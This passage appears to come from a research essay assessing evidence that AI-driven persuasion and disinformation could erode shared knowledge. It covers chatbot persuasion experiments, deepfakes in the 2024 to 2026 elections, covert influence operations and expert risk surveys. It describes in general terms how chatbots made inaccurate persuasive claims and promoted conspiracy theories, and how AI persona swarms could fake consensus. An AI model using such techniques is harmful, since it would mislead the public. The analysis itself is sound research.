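| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
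|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI that beat them and had seen what it would have written in their place. Even so, no individual human in the first two experiments was reliably more persuasive than the AI. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human.

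The AI's advantage seems to come from writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

This is evidence against the idea that AI has already found a psychological trick that people can't resist. It is less reassuring about propaganda, because a propagandist wouldn't have to slow the AI down. The canvassers cost £140 an hour each and could talk to only one person at a time.

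### From opinions to actions

People who change their answers in a survey may not change their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether a conversation with an AI made people more likely to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, they had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Across two experiments with 14,779 British adults, the conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

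The versions of the AI that changed the most opinions did not win the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero in both experiments. Packing the conversation with facts was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not yet support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

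AI also beat the professional canvassers at raising money. In the last experiment of the contest with experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

The argument that disinformation would worsen an epidemic depends more on people's behaviour than on their opinions. A chatbot that hardly changed the average view of a vaccine might still persuade people who already distrusted it to stay away from the clinic or to join a protest. But refusing a vaccine during a deadly epidemic could be fatal, which makes it a much weightier decision than signing a petition. Hackenburg and colleagues say that their results may not extend to higher-stakes decisions such as vaccination.

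### How long the effects last

Most of the persuasion wears off within months.

| What the AI tried to change | Effect straight after | Time until follow-up | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions on British policies (GPT-4o, 2025) | About 9 points | 1 month | 36% to 42% of the effect |
| Support for Harris or Trump | 2 to 3 points | 1 month | About a third |
| Opinions on British policies (contest with experts) | 12.9 points | 5 to 10 months | 1.9 points |
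| Donations to Save the Children | 21 pence of £1 | About 4.5 months | No detectable effect |

The human persuaders in the contest with experts did worse. Their effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

The AI's remaining effect of 1.9 points is also uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3. Still, it is surprising that a 14-minute conversation had any effect after so long. If the effect shrank by 60% every month, only about 0.01% of it would remain after ten months. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and participants, but it suggests that a small part of the change fades much more slowly than the rest.

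An earlier experiment found that conversations with a chatbot can also reduce false beliefs, and that this change was more durable. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and had a chatbot argue against it. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. Perhaps it lasted because participants had learned specific facts that answered their own reasons for believing.

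### True and false claims

Hackenburg and colleagues used another AI to check 466,769 claims from their conversations. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, and it rated 81% of the claims accurate. But the most persuasive set-ups tended to be less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to argue with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a system with every setting chosen for persuasion would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

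This could mean that falsehoods are more persuasive than facts, or that a model makes more mistakes when it has to produce many claims quickly. To test the first explanation, the researchers told one model to use made-up information, and it was no more persuasive than before. In *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Rand told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". The experiment is a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A model that made many more false claims might have been more or less persuasive.

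In the contest with experts, accurate and inaccurate claims were linked about equally to persuasion. Listeners could also barely tell when claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with the listener's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. Nobody randomly assigned individual claims to be true or false, so these are only associations.

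In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had a chatbot argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. Arguing for the theory raised belief about as much as arguing against it lowered belief. A second conversation, in which the chatbot corrected the false claims, reversed the increase. Telling the chatbot to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories.

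Neither truth nor falsehood therefore had much natural advantage in these conversations. If that is true more generally, what people believe depends heavily on who gets to talk to them and on whether anyone makes the AI stick to the facts. Telling a chatbot to be truthful may not be enough. Vargiu and Nai report that the chatbots in the *Nature* study were told to be truthful, yet those supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in every country tested.

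### Distrust of genuine evidence

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians can gain by calling a true story fake. In five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, participants saw reports of real political scandals, and some also saw an invented statement in which the politician dismissed the report as misinformation. The false denials won back some support, and worked better than apologising or saying nothing. They worked against written reports but had little effect against video. They did not reduce people's general trust in the media.

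So the liar's dividend exists, but in these experiments it did not extend from the politician's scandal to the news as a whole. The result for video may no longer hold, because the experiments came before realistic AI video was widely available. Denials may have worked poorly against video because viewers thought it was hard to fake. On Fallis's account of evidence, recordings should lose this advantage as forgeries become more common. Repeating the experiment with viewers who are used to AI video would show whether this has happened.

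Seeing a fake can also make people less sure of what they see elsewhere. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed about 2,000 British adults versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. The deceptive versions were more likely to leave viewers uncertain than to fool them, and the uncertain viewers trusted news on social media less.

Lower trust can be useful if it makes people more suspicious of anonymous videos, but if they become equally suspicious of a court's findings, they lose a good source. A single question about trust in the news can't distinguish these effects, so researchers need to show people both fake and genuine material and measure whether they get worse at telling one from the other.

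### The distance to epistemic collapse

All these experiments took place under conditions that favour persuasion. Participants in the chatbot studies were paid, and most gave the chatbot their attention for several minutes. Outside an experiment, they could close the window or never open it. If a conversation moved opinions by 10 points but only one adult in fifty chose to have it, the average shift across the country would be 0.2 points, and most of that would fade within months.

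Participants also heard only one side of one issue before answering questions about it. In an election or an epidemic, people hear from relatives, doctors, newspapers and rival campaigns as well. Some of these will contradict the chatbot, and people may trust them more. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their persuaders were all strangers to the participants, and that AI may have no advantage over someone the listener already knows.

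The persuasion experiments measured people's opinions of a policy, a candidate or a conspiracy theory. None measured whether people would accept a court's ruling or an official election result. Changing someone's mind about the minimum wage is ordinary politics, and it would damage shared epistemics only if it also made people less willing or able to find out what is true.

In one respect, the results count against the version of epistemic collapse that Herbert Lin fears, in which reason and evidence no longer guide public debate. The participants responded to evidence, or at least to claims that looked like evidence. People who change their minds after reading dozens of factual claims are easy to mislead, but they still care about facts. The results fit uniform belief, where one power decides what people hear, better than fragmentation, where people trust nobody.

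### Why small effects could still add up

The same experiments could understate the danger if people talked with persuasive AI every day. None of them tested whether the effects of repeated conversations on the same subject accumulate. If each conversation caused a lasting change of 1.9 points and the changes added up, 20 conversations would move a person by 38 points. The total would stay near 1.9 points if the later conversations only repeated the first. The actual total is probably between these two figures.

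Constant exposure would also remove the need to pay people for their attention. Hundreds of millions of people already talk with chatbots every week because they find them useful, and some of these conversations are about politics. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* cites an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of newly published American news articles. Most of this material isn't meant to persuade anyone, but a company or government that wanted to slant it would already have an audience.

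The effect of the slant would depend on whether people also heard from the other side. Suppose again that each conversation leaves a lasting change of 1.9 points and that the changes add up. Ten conversations on the same side would move a person by 19 points, while five on each side would leave them where they started. Competition between persuaders therefore protects people even when each persuader is effective, and a single supplier could remove that protection. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the strongest models could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

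A single supplier's mistakes would also be harder to catch. Readers can compare a thousand newspapers that each make different errors, but if everyone gets the same wrong answer from the same chatbot, checking with a neighbour won't reveal the mistake. In a country where the government controlled that chatbot and blocked its rivals, the experiments' lack of opposing messages would be realistic.

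## What elections, conflicts and epidemics show

Elections are the best-documented test of AI-enabled disinformation outside the laboratory. They have fixed dates and official results, and thousands of journalists look for fakes during campaigns. Wars and epidemics are less well documented, but false beliefs can kill far more people during them.

### A forecast from 2023

Less than a year after ChatGPT's release, commentators were predicting a "tech-enabled Armageddon". Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) replied in *Misinformation reloaded?* that such fears were overblown. They considered whether AI might increase the quantity of misinformation, its quality, and how closely it is tailored to each reader.

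They argued that more misinformation would not reach many more readers. Falsehoods were already easy to produce and plentiful online, yet the average user saw few of them. Most were seen by a small group of very active people, who sought them out because they distrusted institutions or were strong partisans. People's attention is also limited, so a new falsehood has to displace something else they would have seen.

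Better forgeries would not matter much either. People had been able to make convincing fakes with Photoshop for decades, but those who wanted to deceive often just put a false caption on a real photograph. AI could also improve reliable journalism. Because people see far more reliable than misleading content, the appeal of misleading content would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance. Personalised falsehoods would not matter much because the main expense was reaching people, and targeted political adverts had small effects.

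Simon, Altay and Mercier in effect predicted that AI content could multiply without visibly changing election results. They cautioned that most of the evidence came from rich democracies with competitive media. They did not discuss whether chatbots might befriend people and then feed them falsehoods, which they called "entirely speculative".

### The elections of 2024 and 2025

An early count by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found examples of AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections held since January 2023 or due in 2024, according to King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations* (2024). The institute then found 16 confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in Britain's general election of July 2024, and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined, according to IET's *Researchers find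 no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024).

The Alan Turing Institute told the British Parliament in January 2025 that it had no conclusive evidence that AI falsehoods had meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. Stockwell's *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)* gives two main reasons, both consistent with the 2023 forecast. AI produced little of the misleading content compared with politicians and influencers who said false things themselves, and the people who watched deepfakes often already agreed with them.

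The American presidential election had more viral AI disinformation than the earlier contests, though still a moderate amount. The institute tracked three prominent deepfakes. Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024), a law firm's summary, describes how they spread. The ten most influential accounts that shared a deepfake parody of Kamala Harris all belonged to prominent right-leaning Americans, and none looked like a bot. Another deepfake showed a Secret Service agent smirking during the attempt on Donald Trump's life. Of the ten accounts that did most to spread it, three belonged to news organisations and one to a fact-checker. All four reported it as fake, but their reports gave it a larger audience.

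In one survey, 48% of Americans said that political deepfakes had influenced their vote. This is weak evidence that the deepfakes persuaded voters, because studies that ask people how persuasive a message was find much larger effects than studies that measure whether anyone's opinion changed (Simon and Altay, *Don't Panic Yet*, 2025).

Some of the damage had little to do with election results. An apparently AI-edited photograph of a British parliamentary candidate prompted rumours that he did not exist, and he received online abuse. Some people claimed that Joe Biden's televised withdrawal from the presidential race was fake, citing his skin colour as proof. Pornographic deepfakes depicted female politicians in Britain, and Stockwell warns that such attacks could deter women from standing for office.

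The 2024 studies are good evidence against large effects on election results, but they provide little evidence about small ones. Simon and Altay cite a review of 40 field experiments in which ordinary campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million voters saw an average of 754 adverts each over eight months, with minimal impact. It would therefore have been surprising if a few dozen deepfakes had swung a national election. But an AI campaign that moved half a percent of voters could decide a close race, and nobody could detect that effect by comparing the result with the polls.

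Romania's 2024 presidential election is the closest case to an election overturned by online manipulation. That December, the Constitutional Court annulled the first round, which Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate, had won after a surge of support on TikTok. The court cited undeclared funding and the opaque use of digital technology, including AI. Nobody has established how many votes the campaign moved or what AI contributed. Many Georgescu supporters considered the annulment a theft, so the episode damaged trust, but Romania voted again in May 2025 and the winner, Nicușor Dan, took office.

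More than 100 national elections were due in 2025. Stockwell (2025), in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, lists new forms of AI misuse, such as financial scams, attempts to reduce turnout, and planting false material for chatbots to absorb. The list covers what people tried to do, not how many voters stayed at home or believed a chatbot answer based on planted material.

### The American midterms of 2026

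The congressional elections of November 2026 were a harder test of the claim about quantity. The Wesleyan Media Project, a non-partisan group that tracks political advertising, had identified about $50,000 of spending on AI-made adverts in the whole 2024 campaign. By 4 September 2026 it had found at least 164 such adverts and just under $80 million of spending (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). By the last weekend before the vote, there were close to 300 adverts and more than $187 million of spending, according to CNA (2026).

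The growth was partly due to lower costs. A campaign film-maker quoted in IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) said a scene that once cost $2 million to film now cost about $200,000 to generate. Only 27% of the adverts found by 11 October carried a notice that AI had made them. One advert showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, laughing at a card that read "Celebrate 9/11". Another showed James Talarico, a Democrat in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon.

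El-Sayed and Talarico both won, as Democrats did in much of the country. More than 90% of spending on AI adverts had supported Republicans, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026).

The Republicans' loss does not show that the adverts failed, because this was not an experiment. Polls had predicted a Democratic victory, and the Republicans might have lost by more without the adverts. Many of the adverts were also so absurd that they were poor tests of whether AI can deceive viewers. One showed El-Sayed and other left-wing politicians plotting inside a Trojan horse. A Texan programmer told KPBS that he remembered thinking "this is so clearly fake" but could not recall any details. A Republican strategist expects that by 2028 viewers will not be able to tell AI adverts from filmed ones.

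Chatbots could also have given voters false information without anyone trying to deceive them. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports an audit in which most answers about when, where and how to vote were accurate 92% to 95% of the time, with lower accuracy in Spanish. Only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for election information. If each of them asked one such question, about one adult in 200 would have received a wrong answer. That many errors would matter to a local election official, but they would be far too few to prevent a country from settling who won.

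The 2023 forecast that a greater quantity of misinformation would matter little has held up so far, since spending on AI adverts grew several thousandfold with no obvious effect on who won. The experiments also support its prediction that personalisation would add little. The forecast looks weaker on persuasion, because people who talk with a chatbot for several minutes change their minds more than the older research on adverts would suggest. But as far as anyone knows, few voters had such conversations with a hostile chatbot in any of these elections, and the obstacle Simon, Altay and Mercier stressed most was getting people's attention.

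### What companies report about covert campaigns

Unlike the sponsor of an advert, a foreign government usually hides its part in a campaign. Much of what the public knows about covert campaigns comes from reports by AI companies and security firms on the operations they detect.

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent journalists and write their articles. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, says the operatives used seven invented reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. CNA adds that most of the stories were about relations between Iran and the United States rather than the midterms.

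Only about seven of these articles have appeared each month since July 2025. But legitimate outlets published some of them, which weakens the main defence against forgeries, because readers rely on trusted institutions to do the checking. Publication also gives a fake reporter access to the newspaper's existing audience, which an anonymous account would have to build.

Other campaigns had many accounts but few readers. Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian state-backed operation, targeted American, Israeli and French elections at once in early October 2026. It used more than 50 fake accounts on X, more than 150,000 posts, and over 1,000 automated accounts to promote them. Three Chinese-linked groups of accounts got most of their attention from one another, according to the analysis firm Graphika.

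These reports are biased because a company can describe only what it catches. It can see what people do with its own product, but not what someone does with a freely downloadable model on a private computer. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told CNA that some interference in the midterms might come to light only much later, and that targets have reasons to keep quiet. The operations that companies find may therefore be the clumsy ones. But an operation that changed the views of millions would need to reach millions, which is hard to do without leaving traces.

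### Whether the past is a guide

Schroeder and colleagues accept that earlier campaigns achieved little. When Russia's Internet Research Agency tried to influence the 2016 American election on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. But the agency relied on hundreds of workers in St Petersburg to run its fake accounts, according to Swed and Giemza's *Elections, AI, and Influence Campaigns*. Schroeder and colleagues argue that the cost and slowness of human labour explain part of the failure, and that AI is removing these limits.

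They list five changes. One operator could run thousands of AI personas that coordinate among themselves. The personas could map a social network to find the communities most open to a message, and could vary their posts enough to escape detection. The personas could also test millions of small variations of a message and keep whatever worked. They could stay in a community for years and become familiar to its members.

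If this worked, it would overcome the limited demand for misinformation as well as the cost of supplying it. People take cues from what those around them seem to think. A gardening forum with 200 human members and 50 artificial ones might appear to have reached a consensus about a vaccine, even though nobody in it had looked for misinformation. The human members would also treat the 50 artificial members' opinions as independent, even though one operator controlled them all.

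Simon and Altay question whether an AI companion could shift someone's political views, since there is little evidence that people change their politics to match their romantic partners'. This comparison weakens the argument that a single companion could be persuasive. It applies less to the swarm, which would work by faking a majority, something one partner cannot do.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes a true swarm, whose agents share information, adapt and have some autonomy, from simpler botnets and from invented personas that human operators largely direct. By this standard, Doppelgänger, as CNA describes it, looks like a botnet, and the Iranian reporters look like personas run by people. The quiet recent elections are therefore weak evidence about swarms. But there is no record of a successful swarm either, and Schroeder and colleagues call the harms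 they describe conditional. Their argument leaves open whether the next campaigns will succeed where past ones failed.

The philosopher Dan Williams objects that AI helps accurate sources as well as liars, and that governments, scientists and large news organisations can generally afford at least as much of it as a propagandist can. Stockwell reports, for example, that fact-checkers in Britain's 2024 election used AI to decide which claims by politicians to check first. Williams also points out that people were not well informed before AI. In August 2003, a *Washington Post* poll found that 69% of Americans thought it likely that Saddam Hussein had been personally involved in the attacks of 11 September 2001. This false belief spread without deepfakes or social media feeds, and it helped build support for the Iraq War.

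Williams's second point is stronger, because anyone who argues that AI is destroying a shared reality has to say when that reality existed and how much of it remained in 2022. The first point depends on who gains more from the same tools. Simon and Altay think cheaper production probably helps liars proportionally more, because a newspaper risks its reputation if its AI makes a mistake, while an anonymous website has none to lose. Accurate sources could still gain more overall, since they start with much larger audiences.

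### Nuclear crises

Officials and journalists have months to prepare for an election but not for an emergency, the most dangerous kind being a crisis between nuclear-armed states. Sam Stockwell of the Turing Institute calls crisis events "unpredictable and volatile scenarios" in Think Digital Partners' *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (2026).

In December 2016 a website called AWD News claimed that an Israeli defence minister had threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. The story was invented, and it attributed the threat to a man who had already left the post. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, believed it and reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry replied that the quotation was fictitious, and the matter ended there.

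AI had no known part in writing the story. The evidence that the story caused Asif's tweet is very strong, because he was responding to it directly, but there is no evidence that it caused anything more. Nobody died, and there are no known reports that Pakistan raised the readiness of its weapons. The incident shows that a crude fake can fool a minister of a nuclear power, and that the two governments could clear up the mistake quickly when they weren't already in a dispute.

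India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April. India blamed Pakistan and struck targets there on 7 May, and the two countries exchanged missiles, drones and artillery fire until a ceasefire on 10 May. The two governments together reported fewer than 100 deaths on their own sides.

Falsehoods circulated throughout the fighting between India and Pakistan. In one deepfake, a Pakistani military spokesman appeared to admit the loss of two aircraft. It had hundreds of thousands of views, and some Indian news outlets repeated the claim. Indian television channels reported an attack on the port of Karachi that had not happened, and people passed off video game footage as combat. Some of this material was AI-generated, but much of it was old footage, ordinary rumour and bad journalism.

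No public evidence shows that any of these fakes changed a military decision. The governments had their own radar, pilots and intelligence, and real missiles were being fired. False reports of victories could still have made it politically harder to stop fighting, but the leaders agreed to a ceasefire after four days. The conflict was a near-miss in the sense that two nuclear powers were fighting, but nobody has produced evidence that disinformation caused it.

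The United States and Iran went to war in February 2026, and only the United States had nuclear weapons. CNA reports that the fake Iranian journalists published more often after the war began. Their articles were aimed at newspaper readers, and CNA's account of OpenAI's findings contains nothing linking the articles to a decision by either military.

The clearest case of false information reaching people who controlled nuclear weapons was an accident. In November 1979, data from a training exercise made American warning computers display a large Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the radars and satellites, which showed no attack, and stood down within minutes. A forger who wanted to start a nuclear war would have to defeat checks like these, which is much harder than fooling a minister on Twitter. But a nuclear war would do so much damage that even a small chance of success is worth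 guarding against.

### Myanmar in 2017

In Myanmar, AI helped spread falsehoods that people had written. In August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked police posts, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh. Médecins Sans Frontières estimated from surveys in the refugee camps that at least 6,700 people died by violence in the first month. A United Nations fact-finding mission considered 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate.

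For many people in Myanmar, Facebook was practically the whole internet. Posts called the Rohingya animals and invaders and made up stories of crimes and plots. Members of the armed forces ran some of the accounts under false names. Facebook's software ranked posts by predicted reactions, which could favour those that provoked fear or anger. In 2022 Amnesty International concluded that this ranking had actively amplified hatred of the Rohingya.

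No one has produced a reliable estimate of how many of the deaths were due to Facebook posts. The UN mission thought that social media had played a significant part, but said that the extent to which the posts led to violence still needed independent study. There is better evidence of a link in a smaller case from 2014, when a false accusation of rape spread on Facebook in the city of Mandalay, riots followed and two people died.

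The army's earlier campaigns are a reason for caution about the larger claim. They drove about 200,000 Rohingya out of the country in 1978 and about 250,000 in 1991 and 1992, before Facebook existed. In 2017 soldiers again did much of the killing, and their commanders did not need social media to choose whom to attack. Facebook may have done more to build public support for the campaign and to recruit the civilians who joined in.

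Rwanda offers the closest thing to a measurement of how much propaganda contributes to mass killing. In a 2014 study, the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages that could receive a radio station inciting the 1994 genocide with villages where hills blocked the signal. He attributed about 10% of the participation in the violence to the broadcasts. The political scientist Scott Straus had earlier judged the radio's effect to be marginal. If the same 10% share applied to deaths in Myanmar, which nobody has shown, falsehood and incitement would account for about 1,000 of 10,000 deaths, and the other 9,000 people would have died without them.

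### Covid-19 vaccines

Refusal of Covid-19 vaccines probably caused many more deaths than the other cases. The health research organisation KFF estimated that vaccination could have prevented about 234,000 deaths in the United States between June 2021 and March 2022. But people refused for many reasons, including distrust of government, fear of side effects and a belief that they were not in danger, and only some of these reasons came from false information.

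Experiments confirm that misinformation can make people less willing to take a vaccine. In a 2021 study, Sahil Loomba and colleagues showed British and American adults either false claims or accurate information about COVID-19 vaccines. Relative to the group that saw accurate information, the share who said they would definitely accept a vaccine fell by about six percentage points among those who saw the false claims. Like the chatbot studies, this one measured what people said right after seeing the material, and many people outside the experiment never saw such claims.

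In a 2024 study in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand used experiments to estimate how much thousands of vaccine-related stories on Facebook lowered people's intention to be vaccinated, then multiplied the effect by the number of views. Stories that fact-checkers had marked as false lowered intentions by only about 0.05 percentage points per user, because few people saw them. Stories that encouraged doubt but carried no fact-checker's warning lowered intentions by about 2.3 points. One of the most viewed was an accurate newspaper report that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after his vaccination.

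A rough calculation converts these figures into deaths. It assumes that a quarter of American adults were not fully vaccinated, that the change in intentions led to an equal change in behaviour, and that all unvaccinated people ran the same risk. The 2.3 points would then represent about 9% of the unvaccinated, and so about 21,000 of the 234,000 deaths. The stories marked as false would account for fewer than 500. Both figures cover only Facebook, and doubts spread by television, friends and politicians could add a good deal to either.

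The Council of Canadian Academies reached a higher figure by another method. It estimated that about 2,800 fewer Canadians would have died between March and November 2021 if people who thought the pandemic was a hoax or exaggerated had taken the vaccine when they became eligible. The estimate assumes that this belief caused people to refuse the vaccine. Some may have decided to refuse first and adopted the belief to justify it, in which case the true figure is lower.

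It is uncertain how much AI contributed to this. Machine-learning systems ranked the stories that people saw, but people wrote nearly all of them, since ChatGPT was not released until November 2022. Much of the response to Covid-19 also worked despite disinformation. More than five billion people received at least one vaccine dose, and one estimate in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* is that the vaccines prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year.

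### The totals against the thresholds

| Case | AI's part | Deaths, all causes | Share due to falsehood | Evidence of causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan and Israel, 2016 | None known | None | Does not apply | Good for the minister's tweet, none for any military step |
| India and Pakistan, May 2025 | Some deepfakes among many other fakes | Fewer than 100 in the fighting | None shown | No known effect on decisions |
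| Myanmar, 2017 | Ranking of posts | About 10,000 or more | Unknown; perhaps 1,000 if Rwanda is a guide | Reports and sequence of events, no measured effect |
| US vaccine refusal, 2021–22 | Ranking of posts | About 234,000 preventable | Perhaps 500 to 21,000 through Facebook | Experiments on intentions, combined with data on views |

The COVID-19 pandemic killed far fewer people than the threshold of 10% of the world's population, or over 800 million deaths. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, less than 2% of that number, and false information caused only some of them.

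Bostrom and Cirkovic suggest a much lower threshold for a global catastrophe, which ten million deaths would certainly meet. If every country had lost people to misinformation at the Canadian rate, the world total would have been about 580,000 deaths in nine months, or 6% of ten million. This extrapolation is crude because many poor countries had too few vaccines in 2021 for refusal to make much difference, while some countries had far higher death rates than Canada.

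On either threshold, false information has not caused a global catastrophe in these cases, and generative AI's contribution to the deaths is too small to detect. Vaccine refusal comes closest to supporting the claim that disinformation is a risk factor, because false information measurably changed people's intentions to get vaccinated against a real disease. The same rate of refusal would be much deadlier with a virus that killed a tenth of those it infected, though the greater danger might persuade more people to accept a vaccine.

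### What the record cannot show

A short run of good outcomes is weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose AI-made falsehoods had circulated in ten nuclear crises and none had led to the use of a nuclear weapon. At the usual 95% confidence level, this would be compatible with a chance of nuclear use per crisis as high as 26% or as low as one in a million. Human extinction would never appear in the record, because no one would survive to record it.

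Election results are also a poor measure of gradual loss of trust in institutions, which Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, described to CNA as the greater threat. Surveys can measure some of this loss. Gallup found that 72% of Americans had at least a fair amount of trust in the mass media in 1976, 34% in 2022 and 28% in 2025. Most of the decline came before ChatGPT existed. Trust may have fallen faster since then, but three years of data are not enough to separate the effect of AI from that of politics. Trust in the media is also only a partial guide to trust in institutions, since a person can distrust television news and still accept a court's verdict.

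Some experiments suggest that people distrust genuine material too. Simon and Altay cite a review of experiments with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, in which people were good at recognising false news but too sceptical of true news. A small German experiment also found that seeing deepfakes made people rate all kinds of media as less credible, even after they learned that the videos were fake. These results don't show that AI has damaged trust across a whole society, but they suggest that counting only the people fooled by a fake misses part of the harm.

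Efforts to protect the elections may also help explain why they were quiet. After the American government cut back its election protection teams in 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta set up units to watch for harmful content. If those units stopped serious campaigns, the same technology could do more harm in a country where companies make less effort. Saifuddin thinks it is too early to tell whether the safeguards worked, partly because researchers depend on social media companies for the data. Stockwell (2025), in *Lessons Learned*, wants the law to require platforms to give trusted researchers access to data on harmful disinformation campaigns. Without that access, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a swarm failed to persuade anyone or went unnoticed.

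## How experts and institutions rank the risk

Past elections and epidemics are a poor guide to rare disasters, so researchers have also asked experts for their judgement. AI specialists usually rank false information among the dangers that worry them most. Few have estimated the chance that it will cause a catastrophe, and the best-known forecasts of human extinction do not list it as a separate cause.

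### A panel of 272 experts

The Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, contains the most detailed ranking. In three rounds between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 AI risks for the five years to 2030, and 214 of them completed every round. Before the second and third rounds, the experts saw how the others had answered, read their anonymous comments and could revise their own ratings.

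Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies carry on as usual, then assuming that they adopt practical, cost-effective safeguards. The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity under the first assumption.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | 95% interval |
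|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

The five risks are nearly tied on average severity. False information ranks lower only on the chance of a catastrophe, so the experts expected it to do a lot of damage but thought the very worst outcomes were less likely than for the other four. With safeguards, its chance of catastrophe falls to between 5% and 10%, while dangerous capabilities and weapons each remain at 12%.

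The rows are not strictly comparable. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the group of raters differs from row to row. "Dangerous capabilities" also includes an AI system's ability to persuade, manipulate and plan political strategy, so some of the 21.5% may reflect the same fears as the bottom row.

The study places deliberate AI-enabled disinformation campaigns under "disinformation and influence", together with malicious surveillance and automated censorship. "False information" is a weaker match because the study defines it as falsehood that AI systems produce or spread inadvertently, such as a chatbot's invented medical advice. Of the 24 categories, "loss of consensus reality" is the closest to epistemic collapse. It covers personalised misinformation that isolates people in separate bubbles and weakens their shared sense of what is real.

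Neither of these was among the five most severe risks, the only ones in the study's table of catastrophe probabilities. Both must have had an average severity of 3.44 or less and, like every risk in the study, more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Their chances could still have been 12.8% or higher, because a risk with a lower average severity can be more likely to cause a catastrophe.

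Disinformation and loss of consensus reality ranked higher when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. Disinformation and influence was chosen by 22.1% of them, and loss of consensus reality by 21.6%. The same share chose dangerous capabilities (21.6%), and slightly more chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%). If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. Some experts may have picked both disinformation and loss of consensus reality, so the share who picked at least one could be anywhere from 22% to 44%.

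### What the panel counted as a catastrophe

In this study, a catastrophe means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a comparable scale. Examples of intangible harm include "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" and a worldwide breakdown of trust in which people cannot tell what is true.

Epistemic collapse therefore counts as a catastrophe by definition, even if nobody dies and the world recovers. The thirty-year breakdown would easily qualify, but so would a much smaller event, because $100 billion is about a thousandth of annual world output, and a million deaths is about an eight-hundredth of the threshold some forecasters use for a global catastrophe, which is 10% of the world's population. A 12.8% chance of a catastrophe in this sense is compatible with almost any view about how likely human extinction is.

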